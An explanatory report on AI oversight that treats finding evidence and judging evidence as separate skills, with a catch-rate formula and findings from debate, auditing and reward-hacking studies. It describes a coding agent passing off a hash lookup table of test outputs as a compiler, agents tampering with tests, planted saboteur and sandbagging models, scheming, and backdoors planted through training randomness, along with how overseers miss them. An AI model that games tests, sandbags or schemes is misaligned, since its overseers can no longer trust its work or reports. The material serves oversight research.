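# Finding evidence and judging evidence as separate skills in AI oversight

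## What elicitation and judgment mean in AI oversight

AI oversight is the practice of checking whether an AI system does what its developers and users want. The overseer may be a person, a team or another AI model, and needs two skills. Elicitation is getting evidence about what the system does, and judgment is deciding correctly what that evidence shows. The two are easy to conflate because most oversight experiments record only whether the overseer reached the right answer.

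A programming example shows the two skills separately. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave AI coding agents thirty large programming tasks, one of which was to write a compiler for the language C, a program that turns C source code into something a computer can run. Each agent got a written specification and a set of visible tests, while the researchers kept a second set hidden. In one run, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, ran the visible test programs through GCC, a real compiler already on the machine, and saved the outputs in a 2,900-line table. It submitted a program that computes a fingerprint (a hash) of any source code it receives, looks up the fingerprint in the table and returns the stored output, without compiling anything.

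An overseer trying to catch this can't rely on the visible tests, because the table contains exactly those inputs. The overseer needs an input on which a real compiler and a lookup table behave differently. Almost any new C program will do, and so will a small change to an old one. For example, adding a comment to a test program changes its fingerprint but should not change a real compiler's output. *TestJack* (2026), a paper on auditing coding benchmarks, recommends this kind of probe, a slight change to whatever input the code seems to single out. An overseer that never tries one fails at elicitation, however good it is at interpreting results. Something similar happened during the run. Codex was working under a search program called AIDE, which compares successive versions by their scores on the visible tests. Earlier in the run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, but AIDE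 chose the lookup table over it because the compiler passed only about half of those tests.

Even if the overseer tries new programs and every one fails, it can still reach the wrong verdict, because honest code often fails in the same way. On a task to build an SQL database, agents tended to write a separate piece of code for each kind of query. Each piece worked alone, but queries that combined several of them broke because the pieces did not share what they knew about tables and columns. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to working through a list of features one at a time, not to deliberate cheating. The database and the fake compiler look much alike in their test scores, but the overseer can tell them apart by reading the source code. If it opens the code, skims past 2,900 lines of stored answers and classes the compiler as clumsy, unfinished work, it has failed at judgment, because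 it already had the evidence it needed.

Some cases are harder to judge. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave agents competition programming problems and made cheating easy by leaving the visible test cases and the testing script in a folder the agents could read and edit. They sorted the results into hardcoded answers, tampering with the tests, honest attempts (right or wrong) and a grey category of "heuristic" solutions, such as a program that solves small inputs properly but returns a fixed number for all large ones. In one borderline case, the testing script required an exact but arbitrary number of decimal places. Anthropic's Claude calculated the correct answer, then compared it with a list of known test values to decide how many decimal places to print. OpenAI's GPT-5, acting as judge, flagged the code as cheating. The researchers disagreed because the program had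 solved the problem and used the list only for formatting.

### The basic terms

Elicitation means getting an AI system, or a second system, to produce evidence about what the first system does. Examples include running a new test, asking a question, staging a fake scenario, and having a rival model point to a flaw. Judgment means deciding correctly what the evidence shows. The target model is the system under examination, and the judge is the person or model that gives the final verdict.

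A weak overseer is a person or model less capable than the system it must check. Weak overseers are the central case in scalable oversight, which *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) describes as the search for training methods that let humans accurately supervise superhuman AI. Nobody has a superhuman system and known correct answers to every question of interest, so experimenters weaken the judge artificially. Some hide from the judge a text that the other participants can read. Others let the judge see everything but use a smaller model as the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) points out that these handicaps differ, because a judge without the text lacks evidence, while a judge shown a complete but difficult answer has to verify it.

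Hypothesis formation means thinking of the right explanation for the evidence before anyone can check it. For example, an investigator adds a comment to a test program only after suspecting something like a lookup table. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) lists three ways an automated investigator can fail to benefit from a good tool. It can leave the tool unused, which is a failure of elicitation. It can mistake noise for signal, which is a failure of judgment. It can also have the relevant evidence but never form a hypothesis from it, which does not fit neatly into either category.

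Decisive evidence is evidence from which a competent judge would reach the right verdict. For the fake compiler, the source code is decisive, but a bare list of failed tests is not. The catch rate is the share of bad behavior that an overseer catches. It is roughly how often the overseer obtains decisive evidence multiplied by how often it then judges that evidence correctly. The false alarm rate is how often the judge reports bad behavior when it has no decisive evidence of any. The bottleneck is the skill where a small improvement would raise the catch rate most.

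### The other meaning of "elicitation"

Much of the literature on AI testing uses "elicitation" in a different sense. The UK's AI Security Institute uses it to mean bringing out a model's full capabilities, so that a test does not understate what the model can do. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* treats it as the step of a capability evaluation in which the developer works on the model until its score on a practice task can serve as an upper bound. Capabilities here are skills, as opposed to propensities, which are what a model tends to do when left to itself.

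Oversight is mostly about propensities. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (Li, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) uses "behavior elicitation" to mean searching for prompts that make a model show a particular behavior, such as inventing facts, which is much closer to the meaning used here. The goal of a capability test is usually the score, and answers are judged against a key, whereas elicitation for oversight produces evidence that somebody still has to interpret.

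The two meanings can overlap. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) concerns models that deliberately perform below their ability on a test, which is called sandbagging. One way to look for sandbagging is to train the model on the task and see whether its score jumps. The tester draws out the model's full ability to learn about concealment, but still has to judge whether a jump means the model was hiding something or only learned something new.

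### How the main procedures divide the work

In debate, two models argue before a judge, usually for opposing answers. In the version described in *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), both models see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and the judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. In one example, about where to go on holiday, one debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debaters find the evidence and the judge weighs it, so the judge did not have to think of passports. The scheme depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

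Irving and colleagues support the idea with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to compute. The analogy separates finding evidence from judging it. Let *H* stand for the checks that the judge can carry out unaided. If a model supplies evidence *x* about a question *q*, the judge can settle questions of the form ∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*), meaning that some *x* passes the check. This is the class NP, problems whose answers are easy to check even if they are hard to find. If an opponent can reply with *y*, the form becomes ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*), meaning that some argument survives every reply. With more rounds and perfect play, the judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. *H* stays equally simple throughout, so all of the gain comes from the debaters' search,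 but it depends on the judge being right about the small claim left at the end.

Consultancy is the one-sided comparison case, in which a single model argues for an answer before the judge. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time, without telling the judge when. The consultant had read a short story, while the judge saw only the consultant's arguments and brief verified quotations from it. The consultant therefore controls most of the evidence, and one assigned the wrong answer has a reason to leave out passages that support the correct one. The judge can ask questions, so the judge does part of the elicitation too. In a variant called open consultancy, the consultant chooses which answer to defend.

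In critique, a model called a critic searches a proposed answer for flaws and describes any it finds. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, broke this into smaller tasks: saying whether an answer has a flaw, describing the flaw, and deciding whether a written criticism is valid. In one of their examples, a summary places a story in a medieval kingdom, and the criticism is that the setting is really a video game. A person with the story at hand can confirm this quickly, though they may have missed the error on a first reading. The critic finds the flaw and the human judges whether the criticism is right, on the assumption, in their words, that "verifying a bug in code is easier than finding bugs." Elasky and colleagues study a hybrid called proposer-critic debate, in which one model gives and defends an answer, a critic agrees or disagrees,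 and a judge rules on the answer.

Cross-examination means questioning a model about its own claims to expose errors or contradictions. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe adding it to debate in *Writeup*, a report on debate research at OpenAI in late 2019. They added it because dishonest debaters kept exploiting ambiguity by claiming, when challenged, to have meant whatever suited them at that moment. Under the new rule, a debater picks one of the opponent's earlier statements and questions a copy of the opponent taken from the moment of that statement. The copies cannot communicate, so a dishonest debater must fix every detail in advance or risk giving inconsistent answers, which the questioner can quote to the judge. The questioner elicits the evidence, and the judge has the fairly easy task of comparing two quotations.

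In an auditing game, investigators look for a flaw that others have deliberately trained into a model. The planted flaw gives the organizers a known answer against which to score the investigators, as *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* explains. Roles vary between games. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) prepared five models, three of them trained to sabotage work at Anthropic. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts of the models at work, and a human researcher then had two hours to say which models were saboteurs. The agent did the eliciting and the human gave the verdict, but the agent also did some judging when it scored and summarized the transcripts.

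An investigator agent is a model that autonomously probes a target model for bad behavior. In Li and colleagues' system, an investigator writes a prompt, the target answers, and a separate verifier model scores the answer against a written criterion. Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in 2025, similarly has an "auditor" model that stages scenarios for the target, with invented tools and tool results where needed, and a "judge" model that scores the transcripts. The agent in *AuditBench* has more to do. It questions a model with a hidden behavior, such as a secret political loyalty, and then submits ten guesses about what the behavior is. A classifier compares the guesses with the truth. The agent has to elicit evidence, form hypotheses and interpret what it sees, while the classifier has little to judge because it is given the correct answer.

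### Why the split matters in practice

Imagine two audit teams that each catch sixty of a hundred badly behaved models. The first finds decisive evidence in sixty cases and reads it correctly every time. The second finds decisive evidence in all hundred but misreads it in forty. The first team should spend its money on finding more evidence, through more hidden tests, more varied scenarios, or investigators with better training or more time. None of that would help the second team, which needs a stronger judge or transcripts that place the important passage where a tired reader will see it. Neither team can tell from its overall success rate which skill to improve, and researchers disagree about which one weak overseers usually lack.

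Identifying the cause of an error requires examining individual cases. Michael and colleagues reviewed their judges' wrong verdicts and separated debates in which the honest debater had overlooked useful evidence from those in which the judge had ended the debate too early. These errors call for better debaters and more patient judges, respectively.

Even then, the label can mislead. One programming problem in *EvilGenie* had a faulty test case, and some agents wrote code to satisfy it in violation of the problem statement. GPT-5, as judge, did not flag this. It had received only the problem statement and the agent's code, without the tests, and from those the code could easily pass for an honest mistake. What looks like poor judgment may therefore be the result of missing evidence. Gabor and colleagues consider the case debatable. The missing tests may also explain why GPT-5 took the list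 of decimals for cheating, since it had no way to see how strict the testing script was. A more capable judge might have made both errors too, so the obvious first step is to show the judge the tests.

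## How to measure the two skills separately

An overseer's catch rate depends on several quantities. The formula below shows which of them an experiment has to measure to determine which skill is lacking. It is an illustration made up for this report, and it ignores some things that matter in real audits.

### A formula for the catch rate

Suppose an overseer investigates a model that really does behave badly. Let *e* be the chance that the investigation yields decisive evidence, and *j* the chance that the judge flags the model given such evidence. Let *f* be the false alarm rate. The catch rate *D* is then

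*D* = *e*·*j* + (1 − *e*)·*f*

The first term is the rough catch rate from the previous section. The second adds lucky catches, where the judge had no good grounds for its verdict but happened to be right.

Raising *e* by one percentage point adds *j* − *f* points to *D*, because the extra cases are flagged at rate *j* instead of rate *f*. Raising *j* by one point adds *e* points, because better judgment helps only where there is decisive evidence. So a one-point gain in judgment raises *D* more than a one-point gain in elicitation only when *e* is greater than *j* − *f*. The table shows the calculation for two overseers with a false alarm rate of 0.05.

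| Overseer | *e* | *j* | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds little, judges well | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.39 |
| Same, with elicitation doubled | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| Same, with perfect judgment | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| Finds a lot, judges badly | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.365 |
| Same, with perfect elicitation | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Same, with judgment doubled | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.725 |

Like the two audit teams described earlier, each overseer gains almost nothing from the improvement that would greatly help the other. The rule compares equal gains in the two skills without accounting for the effort each gain takes. Swapping in a better judge model may take an afternoon, while building better test scenarios may take months, so the quicker improvement can be the right one even when each point of it is worth less.

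Subtracting *f* from both sides gives *D* − *f* = *e*(*j* − *f*). The left-hand side is the share of bad cases flagged minus the share of harmless cases flagged, so an experimenter can measure it without knowing *e* or *j*. Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, use this score to compare verifiers, which are systems that check whether an AI agent did what its task required. Their own verifier, Sauron, flagged 97% of runs with a planted fault and 2% of clean ones, for a score of 0.95. Neither *e* nor *j* − *f* can exceed 1, so if the formula holds, both must be at least 0.95 for Sauron. A middling score is compatible with very different values of *e* and *j* − *f*. For example, an older verifier, Agent-as-a-Judge, scored 0.36, which could be 0.9 × 0.4 or 0.4 × 0.9.

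Reporting *D* alone would be misleading, because a judge can raise it by flagging more. Every flag on a harmless model is a false alarm. If investigators take 20 independent looks at a harmless model, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Keeping that chance to 5% would require a false alarm rate of about 0.26% per look. A judge that misreads one transcript will probably misread similar ones, so real looks are not independent and the true figure is likely lower than 64%.

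When misbehavior is rare, even a low false alarm rate can make most flags wrong. Suppose 1 model in 100 is bad and the overseer has a catch rate of 0.73 and a false alarm rate of 0.05. Out of 10,000 models, it flags 73 of the 100 bad ones and 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so only about 13% of its flags are correct. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01 would raise that to about 42% with almost no change in the catch rate. For the same reason, a raw success rate needs correcting for the judge's errors before anyone treats it as a rate of bad behavior.

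### Same evidence, different judges

One way to isolate judgment is to show several judges the same evidence. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) did this for reward hacking, where a model satisfies a test or grader without doing the task. Six language models rated how likely each of 5,021 responses and agent transcripts was to be a hack. Earlier researchers had already labelled each one as hacking or clean. False alarm rates ran from 2.2% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 35.3% for GPT-5 Nano. All the models except Grok, which did not cover one dataset, read the same material, so differences in elicitation cannot explain the gap between Gemini and GPT-5 Nano.

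A judge can have a high false alarm rate just because it flags too readily. Quan and colleagues therefore also report AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen hack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean case (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). GPT-5 Nano scored 0.817, and the best judge, Qwen 3.5 Flash, scored 0.962. So GPT-5 Nano was worse at telling hacks from clean cases, as well as quicker to flag.

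*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller test of the same kind. Bloom is an open-source tool from Anthropic that generates scenarios to bring out a chosen behavior, runs them on a target model and scores the transcripts. The team scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared those scores with the scores from 11 judge models. Claude Opus 4.1 came closest, with a correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75. The team had refined the judge's instructions around those two models' mistakes, which probably explains part of their lead.

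This design can show that one judge reads a given kind of evidence better than another, but not how often an overseer would have obtained that evidence. The ranking also may not hold for other material. In *RH-Detect*, the four strongest judges with full coverage were 10.7 to 15.9 points less accurate on two datasets of long transcripts with tool use than on the other datasets. GPT-5 Nano was 9.4 points more accurate on those two than on the rest, and slightly outperformed all four there.

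Measuring judgment also requires checking whether the evidence was decisive. The judges in *RH-Detect* could see the grading code or the state of the files only if the transcript included them, so some apparent misjudgments may be due to missing evidence, as with GPT-5 and the faulty test case in *EvilGenie*. One remedy is to first label whether each case includes enough evidence to decide it. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) did this for models that answer questions from retrieved documents. An automatic labeller marked whether the documents held enough information for a definite answer, and it agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases. Errors were then counted separately for cases with and without sufficient documents. The larger models of the time did well with sufficient documents, but without them they often gave wrong answers instead of declining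 to answer. Smaller models frequently failed even with sufficient documents. Better retrieval would therefore help the larger models more than the smaller ones, which an overall error rate would not have shown.

### Same judge, different evidence-finders

The opposite design keeps the judge the same and changes who or what looks for the evidence. Gupta and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.1 write a set of scenarios, let four different models act them out with the target, and used Opus 4.1 to judge every transcript. Some targets had instructions to show a quirk, such as growing steadily more enthusiastic over a conversation. The judge's scores for the quirky model and an ordinary one differed by about 1 point on a ten-point scale when GPT-5 ran the conversations, and by about 6 points when the other three models did. The quirk, the scenarios and the judge were the same, so the likely cause is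 how GPT-5 ran the conversations.

Quan and colleagues did something similar within a text. On 800 cases, one model quoted the most suspicious excerpts and a judge saw only those. With Qwen 3.5 Flash in both roles, AUROC was 0.958. It fell by 0.079, to 0.879, when GPT-5 Nano picked the excerpts instead, and by a further 0.091, to 0.788, when GPT-5 Nano also judged them. They did not report the fourth combination, with Qwen picking excerpts for GPT-5 Nano, which is the most interesting one for weak overseers because it would show how far good evidence can make up for a poor judge.

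Sanayei and colleagues also separate access to evidence from the use of it. In each comparison, their verifiers ran on the same language model and graded the same recorded runs, but differed in what they could open and how they searched it. The test had 637 pairs, each matching a run with a planted fault to a clean version. A verifier called Gandalf, which normally cannot see the log of the agent's actions, scored 0.09 on *D* − *f* without the log and 0.67 with all of it. Access alone produced this large gain, but Gandalf still scored well below Sauron's 0.95.

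The remaining gap is harder to classify, because Sauron searches the log in small queries and also has a separate component check each claim against its source. Sanayei and colleagues removed these parts one at a time on a smaller set of 860 criteria. They measured performance with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that drops with both missed failures and false flags. Removing the log lowered F1 by 0.15, from 0.96, and removing the claim-checking lowered it by 0.03, so access to evidence mattered about five times as much as checking it. The formula predicts a pattern like this when judgment is already good, and the underlying model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was the strongest they tried. With a weak judge, checking might matter more than access.

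This design can show that one evidence-finder helps a particular judge more than another does, but by itself it can't show why. A finder can raise the catch rate by turning up decisive evidence more often, or by presenting the same evidence so that the judge understands it, and the verdicts look the same in both cases. The result also may not hold for other users of the evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues found that auditing tools that did well in standalone tests did not always help an investigator agent.

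### Two scores from a single run

A third approach is to have one system report both its evidence and its verdict, and to score them separately. *DetectBench* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses 3,928 multiple-choice questions built from detective puzzles, and scores the passages that models cite as well as their answers. In one puzzle, a property administrator says he saw a man hurrying down from the victim's floor but could not tell whether the man had entered her room. The first statement implies that the administrator was on that floor and the second implies that he was not, so he is lying and is the likely murderer.

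Gu and colleagues also ran a version in which they gave the models the relevant passages. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 56.5% to 64.8%, so missing evidence accounted for only about a fifth of its errors. GLM-4, a Chinese model, gained much more (40.2% to 58.1%), and GPT-3.5 gained hardly anything (33.0% to 34.9%). Human volunteers scored 74.1% on a sample of the questions without being given any passages. The models date from January 2024 and their scores are out of date, but the method is still useful because it directly tests whether finding the evidence was the problem.

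Zou and Xu (2026), in *WORTH Benchmark*, applied the idea to two new mystery stories in Chinese. The author decided which clues would matter before writing the text, then disguised them in it. Models read a whole story with numbered sentences, picked a limited number of clue sentences and named everyone involved in the killing. Zou and Xu could score the answers from 67 of the 70 runs. The table shows averages over five runs per model for the first story.

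| Model | Key clues found (of 12) | Culprits named (of 3) | Innocent people named |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.0 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.4 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.2 | 1.6 | 0.0 |

The model that found the most clues named the fewest culprits, and the model that found the fewest named the most. The contrast was even sharper between individual runs of the second story. One run of Kimi K3 found 10 of the 20 key clues, more than any other run, but named five innocent people and none of the culprits. One run of GPT-5.6 Sol found only five clues, but named two of the three culprits and nobody else.

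The errors were also similar across runs. In 31 of the 37 scorable runs of the second story, the model's list of culprits included the same three innocent people, and 16 runs named exactly those three. One of them was the story's most conspicuous suspect. In 25 runs the model picked a sentence that cast suspicion on someone, but no run picked the sentence just before it, which supplied an alibi. The alibi held only "most of the time", which weakened it, but the difference is still large.

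The study is very small, with two stories and five runs per model on each. GPT-5.6 Sol's total scores on the first story ranged from −4 to 25 out of 53, so a few more runs could change the models' ranking. The reversal did not appear in the second story, where GPT-5.6 Sol had the best average clue score of eight models and the second-best culprit score. Some of the errors arguably come from debatable scoring choices. The answer key for the first story lists the narrator, who helped unwittingly, as a culprit, and no run named him, although several described what he had done. The list of key clues for the second story omits a sentence about footprints near the body that all 37 scorable runs selected.

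Even a much larger version would leave the direction of cause unclear, because the models gave their clues and culprits in the same answer. A model may have settled on a suspect first and then looked for sentences to match. Zou and Xu plan a version that marks the key clues for the model, much like the passages supplied in *DetectBench*, but they have not run it yet. They also have not reported human scores.

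Both benchmarks also differ from oversight because the models had the full text and did not have to question anyone or run a test. Picking out the right sentence is closer to noticing evidence than to eliciting it, so the benchmarks separate noticing a clue from working out what it means. On a strict definition of finding evidence, a low clue score is a failure of judgment.

### What would show two distinct skills

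Two noisy measures of a single ability will sometimes disagree, so different scores don't by themselves show that the skills are separate. A more convincing result would be what psychologists call a double dissociation, in which one change, such as extra training, improves evidence-finding but not accuracy on fixed evidence, and another change does the opposite. Two overseers could also show this if one reliably found more evidence and the other reliably judged evidence better. The pattern would have to hold on new tasks. A model's evidence-finding score on one set of cases should predict its evidence-finding score on another set better than it predicts the accuracy of its verdicts there.

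Finding and judging evidence could be separate skills even if scores on the two are correlated. Gu and colleagues found that the models and prompts that detected more evidence in *DetectBench* also tended to give more correct answers. This could be because the evidence helped them answer, or because stronger models are better at most things.

The most informative experiment would pair every evidence-finder with every judge. If the formula holds, *D* − *f* is the product of a number that depends only on the finder and a number that depends only on the judge. A finder that obtains decisive evidence half as often as another should therefore have half the *D* − *f* with any judge. If a strong judge benefits from the better finder and a weak one does not, the two skills interact, and a single figure for each skill would not predict how a new pairing will perform. The three combinations in *RH-Detect*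 are a step towards this experiment, although AUROC is not the same measure as *D* − *f*.

### Where the formula breaks down

The formula assumes that *e* and *j* can change independently, but better elicitation often turns up subtler cases, which are harder to judge. Suppose half of the bad models are blatant, and the overseer always finds decisive evidence against them and reads it correctly 95% of the time. The other half are subtle, and the overseer finds decisive evidence against 20% of them and reads it correctly 40% of the time. Overall, *e* is 0.6 and *j* is about 0.86. If better tools raise the 20% to 80%, *e* rises to 0.9, and the formula with the old *j* predicts a catch rate of 0.77. The true rate is 0.64, because the average *j* has fallen to 0.71. A researcher who saw only the averages might conclude that the overseer had become worse at judging, when it had only received harder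 cases.

Evidence also comes in degrees, but the formula treats it as either decisive or not. Joren and colleagues found that leading models answered correctly 35 to 62% of the time when the documents were insufficient. Some of these answers came from background knowledge, some from luck, and some from incomplete documents that filled a gap in what the model knew. Inconclusive evidence can also make a judge overconfident. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84% of questions when it had no documents, but only 52% when it had some. An overseer that gathers a lot of suggestive but inconclusive material may therefore raise both its chance of finding something decisive and its false alarm rate.

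A judge that lacks decisive evidence can also do worse than chance. Some of the faults that Sanayei and colleagues planted were claims by the agent that contradicted the actual data. A judge called Autorubric, which could read the agent's log but not inspect the data, flagged the clean runs far more often than the faulty ones, for a score of −0.94. If it had only lacked evidence, it should have flagged both equally often and scored about zero. Something in the faulty runs apparently made them look better than the clean ones.

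Finally, later questions in an investigation usually depend on how the overseer judged earlier answers. An auditor who mistakes a strange reply for a harmless slip will not follow it up, and so may never find the decisive evidence. Experimenters would count this as a failure of elicitation, although an early misjudgment caused it. Bloom has a version of this problem because the model running a conversation stops once it has brought out the behavior or run out of turns, so it must judge whether the behavior has appeared. When Gupta and colleagues swapped that model, they replaced a judge as well as an evidence-finder. Experimenters can avoid this problem by fixing the questions in advance, but then they no longer measure how well an overseer follows up a suspicious answer.

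## Three views on which skill limits weak overseers

A weak overseer might miss bad behavior mainly because it rarely finds decisive evidence, or mainly because it misreads the evidence it has. A third view is that dividing the work into just two skills is a mistake. Each view has a serious case for it, but none has an organized group of supporters. The writers who come closest to defending one of them were mostly writing about other topics, such as how to search for harmful outputs or whether AI can take over safety research, and some support parts of more than one view.

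### The case that finding is scarcer

Language models accept almost any text as input. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ different strings of 20 words, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe, and real conversations run much longer. Li and colleagues start from the problem that developers want a model to behave well on whatever users send but can test only a tiny part of it.

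Bad behavior may also appear only under a narrow condition. Sheshadri and colleagues trained some models to give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and to behave normally with everyone else. An auditor who never poses as an Anthropic researcher could talk to such a model for weeks without seeing anything wrong. If a behavior turns up in one conversation in a million, an overseer with a random sample of 10,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of seeing it, however well they read transcripts.

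By contrast, an example is often easy to check once somebody has found it. In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike, who worked on AI alignment at OpenAI and later at Anthropic, gives the example of a model that writes an entire code base. A human reviewer will probably miss the subtle bugs. But if a second model identifies a line and an input on which that line goes wrong, the reviewer can confirm the bug far more easily than they could have found it. Similarly, with the fake C compiler, it takes some insight to think of adding a comment to a test program but almost none to see that the output has changed.

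Li and colleagues give a more technical version of this contrast. The forward problem is running a model on a prompt to see what it writes, and the backward problem is finding a prompt that produces a given response. They call the forward problem "inherently simpler." But this supports only part of the view, because somebody still has to decide whether the response is bad. In some of their experiments another model did this, and they report cases where the investigator earned a high score by exploiting that model's mistakes. They also told the investigator which behavior to look for, and an auditor usually does not know that.

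One of their results suggests that skill at finding evidence need not stay scarce. They trained an investigator with 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) against a target with 8 billion. It drew out harmful responses in 84% of test cases, compared with 100% for an investigator as large as the target. So a weak model can learn to find bad behavior in a stronger one, at least when it is told what behavior to look for and can practice on that target.

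### Does "easier to check" mean that a weak overseer can check?

People often argue that, in general, checking work is easier than doing it. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, points out that a sudoku takes a long time to solve but is trivial to check, and that engineers take years to write a site like Instagram but anyone can quickly see whether it works. Leike (2022) makes a fuller case in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, noting that sports fans can tell who is winning without being able to play, shoppers can compare smartphones they could not build, and employers can assess staff in much less time than the staff spend working.

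Of Leike's examples, only the one about bugs compares finding evidence with judging it. The others compare doing a task with evaluating the result, and evaluation includes everything an overseer does, from looking for flaws to deciding whether they are real. The principle could therefore hold everywhere without showing which part of evaluation is harder.

The principle is also relative. If writing a certain proof takes a skill level of 100 and checking it takes 60, an overseer with a skill level of 40 can do neither. Leike's 2022 wording allows for this, since he claims an advantage for assisted humans over "similarly smart AI generators," and a weak overseer is by definition not similarly smart. It may still be able to check the work if checking is easier by a wide enough margin, but somebody has to measure that margin for the kind of work in question.

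Confirming that there are no flaws is also harder than confirming one. A reviewer can confirm a bug by looking at one input, but to certify that a program has no bugs, they would have to rule out a failure on every input. In extreme cases, checking can be harder than doing. Any programmer can write a program that eventually stops, but no general procedure can tell, for every possible program, whether it will stop.

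One reply is that an overseer can refuse work it can't follow and ask for a simpler version. This is reasonable for code or research the overseer commissioned, but it helps much less in an audit of a trained model, which nobody can send back for a more readable one. Leike proposes having other models look for flaws, so that people only need to check the flaws reported. He admits that these models may not find every problem and that people will struggle to know when to trust them. If his proposal works, most of the difficulty of certifying something as safe lies in finding flaws, which favors the view that finding is the scarcer skill.

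Checking gets harder when someone has designed the work to pass. Buyers of nutritional supplements can't test them at home, and Leike observes that the market often fills up with poor products. He also notes that a malicious AI could plant a backdoor, a hidden weakness it can exploit later, in a new model just by controlling the random numbers used in training. A reviewer who didn't know this trick would see nothing wrong in the code. An overseer that suspects code is dangerous can't safely run it to see what happens, and Leike thinks rewriting the code from scratch might then be easier than finding the flaw.

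His best numbers come from peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. A paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review, yet two committees reviewing the same paper agree on whether to accept it 77% of the time. Chance alone would produce much of that agreement, because NeurIPS accepts roughly a quarter of submissions, and two committees that each accepted a random quarter would agree 62.5% of the time (0.25² + 0.75²). Reviewers can also agree and be wrong, particularly if they share the same training and assumptions.

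Even if these objections hold, a weak overseer can often confirm a specific flaw that someone else has pointed out, as long as it can follow the steps needed to confirm it. That would be enough to catch the fake compiler. Some safety questions can't be broken down into steps the overseer can follow, and the opposite view rests mainly on those questions.

### The case that judging is scarcer

An automated auditor can produce far more evidence than anyone can read. In Treutlein and colleagues' audit, the researcher had only about three seconds per transcript. If producing evidence keeps getting easier, the hard part may be deciding what it means.

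Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) give the strongest argument that this will stay hard in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*. They consider a plan in which AI agents gradually take over alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. At each stage, human researchers and the current agents study the next agent and produce an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next agent is not scheming. Scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the assessment could be badly wrong even if the agents doing the research are not scheming.

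The trouble comes from what Bowkis and colleagues call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, where nobody can state clearly what counts as a good answer and people's judgment of the answers is systematically flawed. Deciding whether a photograph contains a bus is fuzzy, because nobody can write down the exact rule, but it isn't hard to supervise, because people get it right. Deciding what a set of experiments implies about a future AI system is also fuzzy, and people may repeatedly err in the same direction. As a precedent, Bowkis and colleagues cite the luminiferous aether, a medium for light waves that 19th-century physicists widely accepted without good evidence.

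Physicists abandoned the aether theory because later work exposed the mistake. Alignment researchers may not be able to correct a mistake in time, since an overconfident assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous system before anyone notices. They also can't put a powerful model in a position to do serious harm just to see what it does. They have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests or small models with planted flaws, and then decide how well the results apply to the system they care about.

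Debate and similar schemes split a big question into smaller ones, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that some of the pieces will still need judgment. For example, an overseer might have to judge how relevant an experiment on a deliberately flawed model is to whether the next agent is scheming. Experts can disagree about this, and a wrong answer could invalidate every assessment that relies on the experiment. Bowkis and colleagues say that existing schemes assume a person can answer each piece clearly and correctly. Splitting still helps if each piece is easier to judge than the whole, but they consider it unresolved how far this is true of alignment research.

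Combining the answers is a separate problem. Bowkis and colleagues imagine that the current agents have written ten papers, each with evidence that the next agent is not scheming. If the papers are independent, the combined evidence is strong. But they may all depend on the same unproven theory of how AI agents behave, in which case they could all be wrong for the same reason.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose an assessor starts with a 20% probability that the agent is scheming, and each of ten papers reports a result that is twice as likely from a safe agent as from a scheming one. If the results are independent, together they are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely from a safe agent, and the probability of scheming falls to about 0.02%. Now suppose all ten papers rely on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, in which case a scheming agent would produce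 the same reassuring results as a safe one. Together, the results are then only 1/(0.9/1,024 + 0.1), or about 10, times as likely from a safe agent, and the probability of scheming is about 2.5%, roughly a hundred times the first figure. Ten more papers that rely on the same assumption would hardly change this, because the ratio cannot exceed 10.

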